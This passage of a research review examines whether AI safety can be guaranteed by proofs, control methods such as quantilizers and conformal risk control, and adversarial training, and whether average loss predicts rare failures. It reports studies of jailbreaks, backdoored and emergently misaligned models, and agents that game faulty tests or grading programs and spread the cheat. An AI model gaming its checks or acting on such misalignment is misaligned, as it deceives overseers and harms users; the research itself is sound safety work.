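Such successes have been rare partly because proofs take a lot of work. Ammann says that the effort of proving software correct has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, and she expects AI to change this. AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs. Nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a small program called a *kernel* checks every step. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that Dalrymple cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop specialised AI for this work, because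 he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that part into tools.

Neither document gives a figure for how much easier proofs have become to produce. Producing proofs more easily should help most with software that people or AI systems have designed to be provable. It will help less with a large neural network, for which a short proof may not exist.

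### Specifications and world models

Even if proofs become easy to produce, they will cover only what somebody has specified formally. Dalrymple and colleagues would like to prove that an AI system never takes an action that might plausibly harm a person, but they accept that "harm" and "cause" are hard to define formally. Even the prescription reader has this problem. Its output should match the dose on the paper, but nobody has a formula for which marks on paper mean 10 mg, which is why the hospital needs a neural network.

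Dalrymple and colleagues reply that theories of harm and causation exist, and that it is sometimes enough to define harm for a particular setting. A hospital could specify that no dose may exceed the drug's safe maximum, which would catch the worst decimal-point errors without any theory of handwriting. They also suggest using several specifications at once, or learning them from data. But a learned specification could have rare errors of its own, and a guarantee based on it would contain the same errors.

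A similar objection is that a proof about a world model holds only if the model is right. Yu (2026), in the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, says that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a catastrophe is at most one in a billion if the world model is right, but engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The proof then shows only that the overall chance of a catastrophe is at most about 1%.

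The usual answer is to make the model pessimistic. A designer who doesn't know how strong the wind will be can include every speed up to hurricane force in the model, and the proof will cover all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this wherever it is feasible. But a model that includes almost every possibility may make it impossible to prove that any useful system is safe. Ammann also wants software that checks whether new observations fit the model while the system is running, so that a backup controller can take over if they don't.

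*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes having AI agents learn world models that can be formally analysed, and cites methods that measure how far a simplified model differs from the original. This direction is sensible, but if the measured error is an average over the agent's experience, it could miss a rare situation in which the model is badly wrong, just as a network's average loss can.

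A perturbation set is a very simple world model, in which the only thing that can happen to an image is a small change to its pixels. Real failures often fall outside it. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels a lot, and a jailbreak needn't resemble any prompt in a test set. Researchers have tried to make the sets more realistic, and the competition included tasks with camera movements and reworded sentences. For the sentences, they generated rewordings, converted each into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The proof covers every point in the box, but a rewording that nobody generated could lie outside it. Angell and colleagues found that wording can greatly affect risk, so missing even one rewording could matter.

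### Proofs about outputs

Some proponents avoid most of these problems by proving properties of an AI system's output instead of the system itself. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An AI system would write the code and a proof that the code meets its specification in every case, and a kernel would check the proof.

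Suppose one program in a million from such an AI system contains a dangerous flaw that violates the specification. The flawed program can't have a valid proof, so the kernel rejects it, and the worst result is a delay. Nobody has to find out which input to the neural network causes the flaw, or how often it happens. This holds even if the network is far too large to verify, and whether its failures are rare, frequent or even deliberate.

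This seems to be the strongest form of the case for proof, because it gives a worst-case guarantee without any theory of the network. The guarantee still depends on the specification. A firewall could meet a specification about which messages to block and still leak passwords if nobody thought to forbid that. As AI systems write more of the proofs, Ammann expects people's trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme aims to help people audit them.

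The approach also suits some outputs much better than others. Engineers can often say precisely what a firewall, a chip or a timetable has to do. No one knows how to specify good advice to a suicidal teenager or a fair summary of a political dispute, and chatbots respond to requests like these every day.

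## The case for control by intervention

A kernel that rejects unproven code limits the harm an AI system can do, whatever happens inside the system. Other methods aim for a similar limit without requiring a proof, by changing what a system trains on, how it chooses between actions, or the setting it works in. These methods are appealing because nobody has to predict or explain every behaviour to bound the harm.

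### When the average is all that matters

If no single error does much harm, a low average error is enough for safety. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions. He explains in *low stakes alignment* that this requires AI systems to be unable to do anything irreversible in the time it takes to collect new data and retrain them. A system in this situation may behave badly for a while when its inputs change, but retraining will correct it before the harm adds up.

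Learning theorists measure the total harm by *regret*, which is the system's total loss over T decisions minus the total loss of an ideal system. Suppose the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights, and after each decision, training moves the weights downhill by η times the slope. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to the ideal ones, and G the steepest slope. Then for each decision,

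2η × (loss − ideal loss) ≤ (fall in squared distance to the ideal weights) + η²G²

So a decision that is much worse than ideal always moves the weights closer to the ideal. The squared distance starts at D² and can't fall below zero, so adding up all T decisions gives 2η × regret ≤ D² + η²G²T. With η = D/(G√T), this becomes

regret ≤ DG√T

The average excess loss per decision is therefore at most DG/√T, which shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions, T, grows. The calculation does not depend on where the inputs come from, so the bound holds even if an opponent chooses them.

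Christiano's target has the same form. He wants the total loss of value to be at most ρk√T, up to a constant factor, where ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause and k is the number of decisions before the system can learn from a mistake. When k is 1 and T is a million, this is 1,000ρ, the loss from 1,000 of the worst possible errors. That limit may be acceptable if the worst possible error is a rude email, but it is worthless if one decision could release a deadly virus, because it would allow 1,000 releases and retraining can't undo even the first.

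Delays loosen the bound. A developer who retrains once a day could treat each day's traffic as a single decision. The bound for a year would then be about 19 (√365) days' worth of the worst possible errors.

Christiano presents the low-stakes setting as an easier problem to solve first and doesn't claim the real world is like this. He warns that AI could cause huge trouble even in that setting, if things got worse in thousands of tiny steps that people didn't understand. Retraining also needs a measure of how good each decision really was, and he expects finding one to be the main difficulty.

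The proof doesn't apply to neural networks, because their loss isn't convex, though Christiano gives informal reasons to expect a similar bound. A theory of typical training could be very useful in a low-stakes setting, because safety there depends on how fast the average error falls after the inputs change, and such a theory might predict that.

### Staying close to a trusted distribution

When a single action can be disastrous, a designer can limit how often the system does anything unusual. *New paper* (2015), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a proposal of this kind by Jessica Taylor, who worked there at the time. Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a trusted *base distribution* of actions, such as the actions people tend to take, and ranks them by a score. An ordinary optimiser would take the highest-scoring action, but a quantilizer picks at random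 from the top fraction q of the base distribution.

Let D(a) now be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions below the cut-off get a probability of zero. Those above it become 1/q times as probable, so that the total is still 1. No action therefore has a probability above D(a)/q. If c(a) is the cost of action a, and costs are never negative, then

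Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution. If a catastrophe counts as 1 and everything else as 0, expected harm is the probability of a catastrophe. So if an action drawn from the base distribution has a 10⁻⁶ chance of causing a catastrophe and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's chance is at most 10⁻⁶/0.01 = 10⁻⁴ per action, or 1 in 10,000.

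Here an average does bound a rare failure. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are catastrophic or whether the score favours them, because it covers the worst case, in which every catastrophic action is in the top 1%. The designer sets the cap on how much more common an action can become, so the inequality is useful here, although it was useless against users who share a jailbreak.

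Developers of language models already use a method with a similar limit. In *best-of-N sampling*, a model generates N replies to a prompt and a second model, called a reward model, selects the one it scores highest. If each reply is harmful with probability p, the chance that at least one of the N is harmful is at most Np. Best-of-100 sampling therefore raises the probability of a harmful reply at most 100-fold, even if the reward model always scores harmful replies highest.

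This limit doesn't prevent more ordinary problems. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the true quality of the chosen replies can rise with N at first and then fall, as the method increasingly picks replies that the reward model overrates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) traces the problem to reward models that are accurate only on typical replies, and tests a remedy that penalises replies whose scores are uncertain.

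#### The price in usefulness

A quantilizer can't do much better than its base distribution. If the scores of base actions follow a bell curve, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Reducing q to one in a million would raise this to about five, but the limit on expected harm would rise from 10⁻⁴ to 1, which gives no protection against a catastrophe with a harm of 1. A quantilizer also caps the probability of brilliant actions, just as it does for terrible ones. With q = 0.01, an action that the base distribution produces once in a billion times can come up at most once in ten million.

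Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but was scored on leaning forward, and an ordinary optimiser learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilizers that learned from recordings of human play beat the optimisers on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, one of which was a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied.

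Repeated use weakens the guarantee. If a quantilizer picks each step of a three-step plan from the top 1%, a particular plan can become a million (100³) times as probable as under the base distribution, so a one-in-a-million catastrophe could become certain. A designer can avoid this by applying the quantilizer once to whole plans, but that requires a base distribution over whole plans.

The base distribution is the hardest part to supply. Nobody can write down the distribution of human actions, so a developer would probably train a model to imitate people. Rare errors barely affect log-loss, so the model could easily be more dangerous than the people it imitates. If people cause a catastrophe once in a million actions and the model does so once in 10,000, the limit for q = 0.01 rises from 0.01% to 1%.

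Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, set the cap from data. They start with a safe *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a new policy trained to perform better. They cap the new policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's, then rescale the probabilities so they add up to 1. To choose β, they start with a very small value and raise it step by step. At each step they estimate the harm by reweighting records of the safe policy's actions, as in importance sampling, and stop before the estimate plus a safety margin exceeds a chosen tolerance.

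They tested this on a language model with 14 million parameters that proposed sequences in an artificial version of biomolecular design. Without a cap, over 80% of the proposals soon broke the rules of the task. The cap kept the rate under control, and a fairly loose one improved the results slightly, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. The best results came with tolerances above 60%, so the experiment is weak evidence about rare disasters. Prinster and colleagues also point out that their guarantee holds on average across situations, and is less informative about whether a particular action is safe in a particular one.

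### Training on the tail

Another approach is to change the training objective so that rare failures count for more. In *adversarial training*, people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail, and developers then train the model on them. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to eliminate failures entirely this way. One language model continued short stories, and a second, the classifier, had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. Contractors attacked the classifier by writing injuries that it would miss, at first unaided and later with a tool that suggested word changes. The researchers also used GPT-3 to paraphrase successful attacks.

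Training on these attacks made the classifier harder to fool. The time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it. On ordinary stories, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the adversarial training. This low rate came mainly from a very strict threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. The training was real progress against attackers, but one contractor could still find a failure in about half an hour, which is far too easy when failures are catastrophic.

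Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) note in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that models trained to withstand elaborate attacks can still comply with a harmful request if it is put in the past tense or translated into another language. They argue that adversarial training leaves these gaps because it protects against small changes to each training example, but the examples leave out many natural ways to ask.

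Hu and colleagues' remedy is to generate more natural requests. They give a language model a harmful reply, have it write 1,000 prompts that could have led to that reply, and train on the 16 most effective. The resulting models withstood a range of attacks considerably better than earlier models. They also prove that the average loss on generated prompts differs from the average on real ones by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss and ε measures how far the distribution of generated prompts is from that of real ones. If M is 1, bounding the difference at one in a billion would require an ε of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and no one could collect enough real prompts to check that.

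Developers can also give more weight to the worst examples they already have. One way is to minimise the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level 0.99, which is the average of the worst 1% of losses. This is equivalent to minimising the highest average loss that any change in the mix of inputs could cause, if no input may become more than 100 times as common. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 applies the same cap to actions instead of inputs. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, use a related method that shifts weight towards the hardest attacks but limits how far the new mix can diverge from the original.

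Reweighting, like a penalty for catastrophes, can't help with a failure that is missing from the training data. Concentrating on the tail also wastes data, because only ten examples in a batch of 1,000 affect the weights at a level of 0.99.

Probabilistically robust learning trains a model to withstand all but a small fraction of the possible changes to each input, which reduces accuracy less than training it to withstand them all. This is sensible if the changes are random, like dust on a camera lens, but an attacker can look for the changes that the training ignored.

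### Calibrated limits at run time

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and decide when to use its output. Suppose the hospital with the prescription reader has a pharmacist check every reading for which the network's confidence is below some threshold. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) develops a method of the same name for choosing the threshold.

The hospital takes n past prescriptions with known doses and raises the threshold until

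(n × average loss + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss and α is the risk the hospital will accept. The loss here is 1 if the system accepts a dangerously wrong reading without a check, and 0 otherwise. With 9,999 prescriptions and α = 0.0002, the number of dangerous readings accepted, plus one, must be at most two. About ten of the 9,999 readings will be dangerously wrong, so the hospital raises the threshold until at most one of them gets through. The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next prescription is at most α.

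The extra B counts the next prescription as a failure in advance. If the old and new prescriptions are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering is equally probable, then the new one is equally likely to be any of the 10,000, so its expected loss is at most the average for the whole set. The proof also requires that raising the threshold never increases the loss on any prescription. It needs no assumptions about the network or the shape of the tail.

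For rare failures, sample size limits this method, as it does other tests. Even with no failures in the calibration data, B/(n + 1) must be at most α, so a limit of one in a billion requires 999,999,999 examples. The rule of three requires three times as many because it gives 95% confidence in the particular system tested. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the conformal guarantee averages over the calibration data as well as the new case, so a hospital with an unlucky sample could have a failure rate above the limit. When Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the share of tumour pixels that a system for gut images would miss, the system missed an average of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have been above 10%.

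#### Applications to language models

Researchers have recently applied these methods to language models, with much looser limits than a catastrophe would require. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) studied 716 combinations of models, tasks and confidence scores, in which a model could decline to answer. At error limits below 20%, which Kotte counts as strict, the three statistical bounds compared could certify 51, 72 and 80 combinations. Prinster and colleagues used an extended version to filter medical answers from GPT-3.5, and kept the share of false claims at or below each target. They had to extend the method because it required that a stricter threshold never increase the loss, and removing claims can raise the share that are false.

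The same idea can limit an agent's actions. *CORA* (2026) applies it to an AI system that operates a phone, and keeps the rate of harmful actions the system carries out within a limit set by the user. Many AI products also combine several models, with a small one passing hard questions to a larger one. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) examines how separate checks on each stage could guarantee the safety of the whole system. If each of three stages can answer up to 1% of all questions wrongly, the total could reach 3%.

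Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail. It fails when a new jailbreak spreads or when a model keeps learning from its own use. Some methods drop it but limit only the long-run average. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi (2026) sought a guarantee that holds at every moment for a single deployment. The method keeps a running tally of evidence for each possible threshold and uses only those the evidence so far supports. In tests that included adversarial shifts and models that were still training, it was the only one of ten methods that kept its guarantee in every setting without refusing to answer altogether. It still controls an error rate among the answers given, so a single disastrous answer could be consistent with the guarantee.

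### Taking the most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose limiting the risk of each action rather than the average risk over many. Their system uses evidence to update the probabilities of many theories of how the world works. Before the agent acts, the system finds the highest chance of harm under any plausible theory and blocks the action if that chance is too high.

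For example, suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the chance of harm from some action is one in a million under the first, one in 1,000 under the second and one in two under the third. The probability-weighted average is about 0.5%. The cautious rule sets a number α and counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. With α = 0.05, the third theory doesn't count and the estimate is one in 1,000, but lowering α to 0.005 includes it and raises the estimate to one in two.

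Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never below the true chance of harm. The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's current probability, which never rises on average as evidence comes in. A relative of Markov's inequality then implies that the chance of this reciprocal ever growing by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. If it never grows that much, the true theory's probability stays above α, so the theory always counts as plausible. The theorem doesn't require the data to be exchangeable.

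It requires the true theory to be on the list from the start, with a probability above zero. The system must also calculate the probabilities exactly, and each theory must define what counts as harm. If the true theory starts with a probability of 1% and we want δ to be one in a billion, α has to be below 10⁻¹¹. At probabilities that low, some theory will predict disaster from almost anything.

The researchers saw this excess of caution in a simple experiment, in which an agent chose between ten levers that paid out rewards but exploded if a reward was too high. The agent rarely died when α was very low, but it could do almost nothing, and it died often when α was close to 1. At values in between, the rule had no consistent advantage over averaging the theories. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among the open problems, along with the possibility that an agent learns to exploit errors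 in a neural network that estimates the risk.

### What control still has to assume

The quantilizer bound, conformal risk control and the Bayesian bound all work for an agent or a network that nobody understands. In that sense, control does not need a theory of deep learning. But each method starts from something that people already trust, and the evidence for trusting it has to come from outside the method.

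A quantilizer preserves most of the safety of its base distribution but can't add any. Suppose a developer wants a quantilizer with q = 0.01 to cause a catastrophe at most once in a billion actions. Actions drawn from the base distribution must then cause one at most once in 100 billion. Showing this by testing would take about 300 billion trials without a catastrophe, according to the rule of three.

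Adversarial training and conformal risk control need a reliable way to recognise failures. Ziegler and colleagues assume that developers have one during training, even if it is impractical to use on every output later. People could recognise injuries in short stories, but they might not be able to tell whether a plan for a new chemical plant would lead to a disaster. The Alignment Research Center knows of no automatic detector that could.

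A bound on the stakes can be much easier to establish. If an AI agent can spend money only from an account that holds $500 and has no overdraft, it can't spend more than $500, whatever its reasons. Showing this takes some knowledge of banking and computer security, but none of neural networks. Control is most convincing for tasks like this, where people can cap or reverse the effects of an action. It doesn't suit a chatbot that might explain how to make a biological weapon, because nobody can take the explanation back, and the harm depends on what the reader does with it.

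## Does typical behaviour determine rare behaviour?

When nobody can limit or reverse the harm an AI system might do, people need to estimate how often it will fail. A theory of average behaviour could provide that estimate if rare failures depend on the same few variables as the average loss, such as a model's size, its data and its learning rate. Developers might then predict a planned model's failure rate much as they now predict its loss. But if rare failures depend on details that the average does not determine, two models could have the same values for every variable in the theory and still fail at very different rates.

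Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to break down in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and they accept this in exchange for a simple picture elsewhere. Whether catastrophic failures are among these cases is an empirical question.

### Equal scores, different failures

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies began with the same pretrained weights and saw the same examples, and differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a small final layer. On new sentences of the same kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

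The researchers then gave the copies a diagnostic set designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This fails when the subject and object change places, because a doctor can visit a lawyer without the lawyer visiting the doctor. On pairs like this, the copies scored from 0% to 66%, where guessing would have scored 50%. Results were fairly consistent in five of the diagnostic set's six main categories, so equal test scores left some behaviour undetermined, but far from all of it.

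These differences were partly systematic. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that copies that used the shortcut and copies that didn't lay in separate basins, which are regions of low loss separated by higher loss. A theory that predicts which basin a training run ends in might therefore predict the failure, even though the test score can't.

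D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could produce many different models with about the same expected loss. They contrast this with failures that the data make almost inevitable. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any model that minimised its average loss on those photographs would have learned to use the ink, so someone who studied the data could have predicted the flaw. With underspecification, the flaw depends on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training.

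D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The models averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between models, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on corrupted ones. This is partly because the ordinary scores hardly differed, but something other than average accuracy on ordinary photographs clearly affected the scores on corrupted ones. Similarly, two classifiers for eye disease had nearly identical calibration (how well their stated probabilities match the true frequencies) on four familiar types of camera, but differed markedly on a fifth type that was missing from their training data.

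Both papers measure accuracy on whole categories of unusual inputs, where failures were common. They are good evidence that an average over one distribution doesn't determine the average over another, but weaker evidence about failures that occur once in a million uses. The models were also tiny by current standards.

### Which prompts fail, and how often

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test on models trained to refuse harmful requests. They started with 75 billion-parameter models, pretrained on 25 data mixtures with three seeds each. They ran the same safety training twice from each starting model, which produced 150 models, and sampled 20 replies from each of these to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Then they compared how often each prompt worked on different models.

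| What two models have in common | Average correlation between their failure rates, prompt by prompt |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Different data and separate pretraining runs | 0.779 |

The pretraining run affected which jailbreaks worked much more than the data did. Out of 91 attack templates, the same one worked best on two models 67% of the time if they shared a pretraining run, but only 27% of the time if they had the same data and separate runs.

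Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice, with the same starting weights and the same order of data. The runs differed only in small, uncontrolled details of how the hardware and software did the arithmetic. The resulting models correlated with the original and with each other at 0.844, not much higher than the correlation between models with different seeds. No theory could predict the differences between these models from the training recipe alone.

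But a safety case may depend only on how often a model fails, not on which prompts, and the recipe mattered more for that. The data accounted for about 49% of the variation in overall failure rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the seed of the safety training for 19%, all with wide margins of error. The correlation of 0.811 between two separately trained models is also fairly high, and squaring it shows that they share about two-thirds of the variation between prompts. Some jailbreaks are stronger than others, and a theory of typical models could plausibly explain that shared variation.

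These failures were common. After correcting for errors by the automatic judge, Chang and colleagues estimate that the models complied with about 28% of the jailbreak prompts on average. The run-to-run differences could be larger or smaller for failures that happen once in a million prompts.

There is some reason to expect differences between training runs to be larger for rare behaviour. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models trained with different seeds. The models came to agree faster and more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones. Larger models grew more alike late in training, while the smallest never did, so scale may reduce the differences. Chang and colleagues found a similar gap between shared and separate runs at 150 million, 300 million and a billion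 parameters, but results at those sizes are weak evidence about today's largest models.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training on a narrow task can also change behaviour that the task doesn't measure. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For instance, when a user was tired of her husband, it recommended hiring a hitman. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after training was about 50%.

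Betley and colleagues then trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for the flaws, for example to teach a class. These models showed no similar misalignment. Because the code was the same, measuring how much insecure code each model writes would not identify the misaligned ones. The researchers also trained models with backdoors, which misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. If the trigger were a rare word, such a model would seldom misbehave in ordinary use.

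Researchers have since found the effect with other kinds of data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three models trained on narrow medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of prompts outside the training domain. These rates are close, but models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour across eight models and 13 training sets.

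Other work suggests that behaviour is more closely linked to the loss. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually rose as the loss on the narrow training data fell. They then looked for exceptions by training one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No run behaved meaningfully better than another at the same or a lower loss. The largest apparent advantage shrank as they tested on more questions, which suggests it was mostly sampling noise. This is direct evidence that loss can determine broader behaviour, at least when the starting model and the data stay the same.

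Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found a less regular pattern across models. They trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each. Two models became misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned 93% of the task, on average, before misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore recommend stopping training early, whereas Betley and colleagues doubted that such a simple remedy would work. The 93% figure can be consistent with the findings on financial advice if the loss keeps falling slightly after a model has nearly mastered its task. A small improvement in average loss would then come with a large change in behaviour elsewhere.

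Larger models tended to become more misaligned, but the correlation was 0.67, so size accounted for only 45% of the variation. Scaling laws for loss are far more precise. Only models with more than 200 billion parameters became misaligned with both seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in which the larger ones seemed less misaligned, though that result was not statistically significant.

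### A power law from repeated attempts

Some regularities do extend to rare behaviour. If people try to jailbreak a model again and again with the same set of harmful prompts, the share of prompts that never succeed often falls as a power law:

share still unbroken after k attempts ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this is odd. If one attempt with a certain prompt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. With p at 1%, it is 37% after 100 attempts and only 0.004% after 1,000. A power law falls much more slowly.

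This happens because p varies enormously from prompt to prompt. Suppose that half of the prompts have a p below 0.1, a quarter below 0.01, an eighth below 0.001, and so on. After 100 attempts, most prompts with a p well above 1/100 have succeeded and most with a p well below it haven't, so about a quarter remain. After 1,000 attempts, about an eighth remain. Each tenfold increase in attempts halves the number remaining, which is a power law with b = 0.3. Each prompt's chance of not having succeeded still falls exponentially, but the prompts left are increasingly those with a tiny p.

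In general, suppose the density of prompts near p = 0 is C × pᵇ⁻¹. For large k, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e⁻ᵏᵖ wherever it matters, so the unbroken share is

∫ e⁻ᵏᵖ × C × pᵇ⁻¹ dp = C × Γ(b) × k⁻ᵇ

where Γ(b) is a number that depends only on b. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, under mild conditions: a power law in the aggregate implies a tail of this shape.

They found such tails in data from 159 harmful prompts that other researchers had tried on several leading models of the time, and in data from small models attempting 128 mathematics problems. One exception, Meta's Llama 3 8B, supports the explanation. Its unbroken share fell faster than any power law, and they point out that every prompt had succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so no very resistant prompts were left to form a tail.

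So two numbers, a and b, can summarise much of a model's rare behaviour. In tests on artificial data, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated b with about a tenth of the usual error by fitting the distribution of p directly. But the average success rate doesn't determine b. Suppose every prompt has a 10% chance of succeeding against model A, while against model B half the prompts have a 20% chance and half have a one-in-a-million chance. With one attempt per prompt, the average success rate is about 10% for both models. After 100 attempts per prompt, nearly every prompt has succeeded against A, but only about half have succeeded against B. Like the forecasts of a model's riskiest query, the power law extrapolates from measurements of the tail. A theory of averages would have to derive b from how a model was trained.

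### Failures that spread

The power law also assumes that attempts are independent. This is reasonable for repeated replies to one prompt, because the computer draws each reply with fresh random numbers, but much less reasonable for AI agents that can see one another's work.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of each member's code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

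Even when an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one in the record still cheated. The effect also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The 94% may not apply to other work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

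These figures show how badly a forecast can go wrong if it multiplies individual probabilities. Suppose five agents work in turn, and harm occurs only if all five cheat. Someone who had tested the agents alone and assumed independence would calculate

0.07⁵ ≈ 0.0000017, or about 1 in 600,000

But if each agent sees the accepted work of those before it, the first cheats with probability 7% and each of the others with probability 94%:

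0.07 × 0.94⁴ ≈ 0.055, or about 1 in 18

The forecast was too low by a factor of about 33,000. Even if a reviewer rejected every cheat and the later agents cheated only 34% of the time, the chance would be about 1 in 1,100, over 500 times the forecast. Testing each agent alone more carefully would not fix this. The 7% was accurate for agents working alone, but once agents read one another's output, a failure by one changes the inputs of the rest.

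Something similar has happened without a planted cheat. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to exploit the grading program, and the trick spread within 27 minutes. Although DeepMind had told the agents not to cheat, 14% did, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

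Outside controlled experiments, it is hard to tell whether agents copied a failure from each other or were all prone to it already. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that picked up exploits from a shared message board. They would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Either explanation makes failures correlated, so multiplying the agents' individual failure probabilities would be wrong.

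Correlation also weakens backup systems. Suppose a company has three copies of a model check every request, and each copy wrongly approves 1% of harmful ones. All three would approve a harmful request one time in a million if their errors were independent, but one time in 100 if they all erred on the same requests. The jailbreak results suggest that copies from the same pretraining run would be close to erring on the same requests. A prompt that broke one model at least nine times in ten did the same to another model from that run 75% of the time, and to a model from a separate run on the same data 61% of the time.

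A backup model from a separate training run would therefore help somewhat, because rare failures don't depend only on the training recipe, which also makes them hard to predict from it. If they followed entirely from a few shared variables, a theory might predict them, but every model built to the same recipe would have them too, including the backup.

### A test that could settle it

To find out whether average loss determines rare failures, researchers could train several models independently, select those with nearly the same loss, and compare their tails by estimating a high quantile for each, such as the risk that only one prompt in 100,000 exceeds. In a sample of a million prompts, about ten would lie above that level. Theorists would have to publish their predictions before anyone measured the quantiles, using only the training recipe and average statistics.

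If the quantiles agreed closely and the predictions were right, an average-case theory would have predicted rare behaviour, at least down to one prompt in 100,000. If models with equal losses had quantiles that differed by several orders of magnitude, average loss would not be enough to predict them, but a theory might still succeed by adding another measurable variable, such as the basin where a training run ends. The experiment would have to vary the training recipe as well as the seed. If only the seed varied, a prediction that every model has the same quantile could succeed without any theory.

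Cost is not a serious obstacle for a large company. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project that pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters, each taking about 15,000 GPU hours. They also released smaller models of their own, which would allow a first attempt now.

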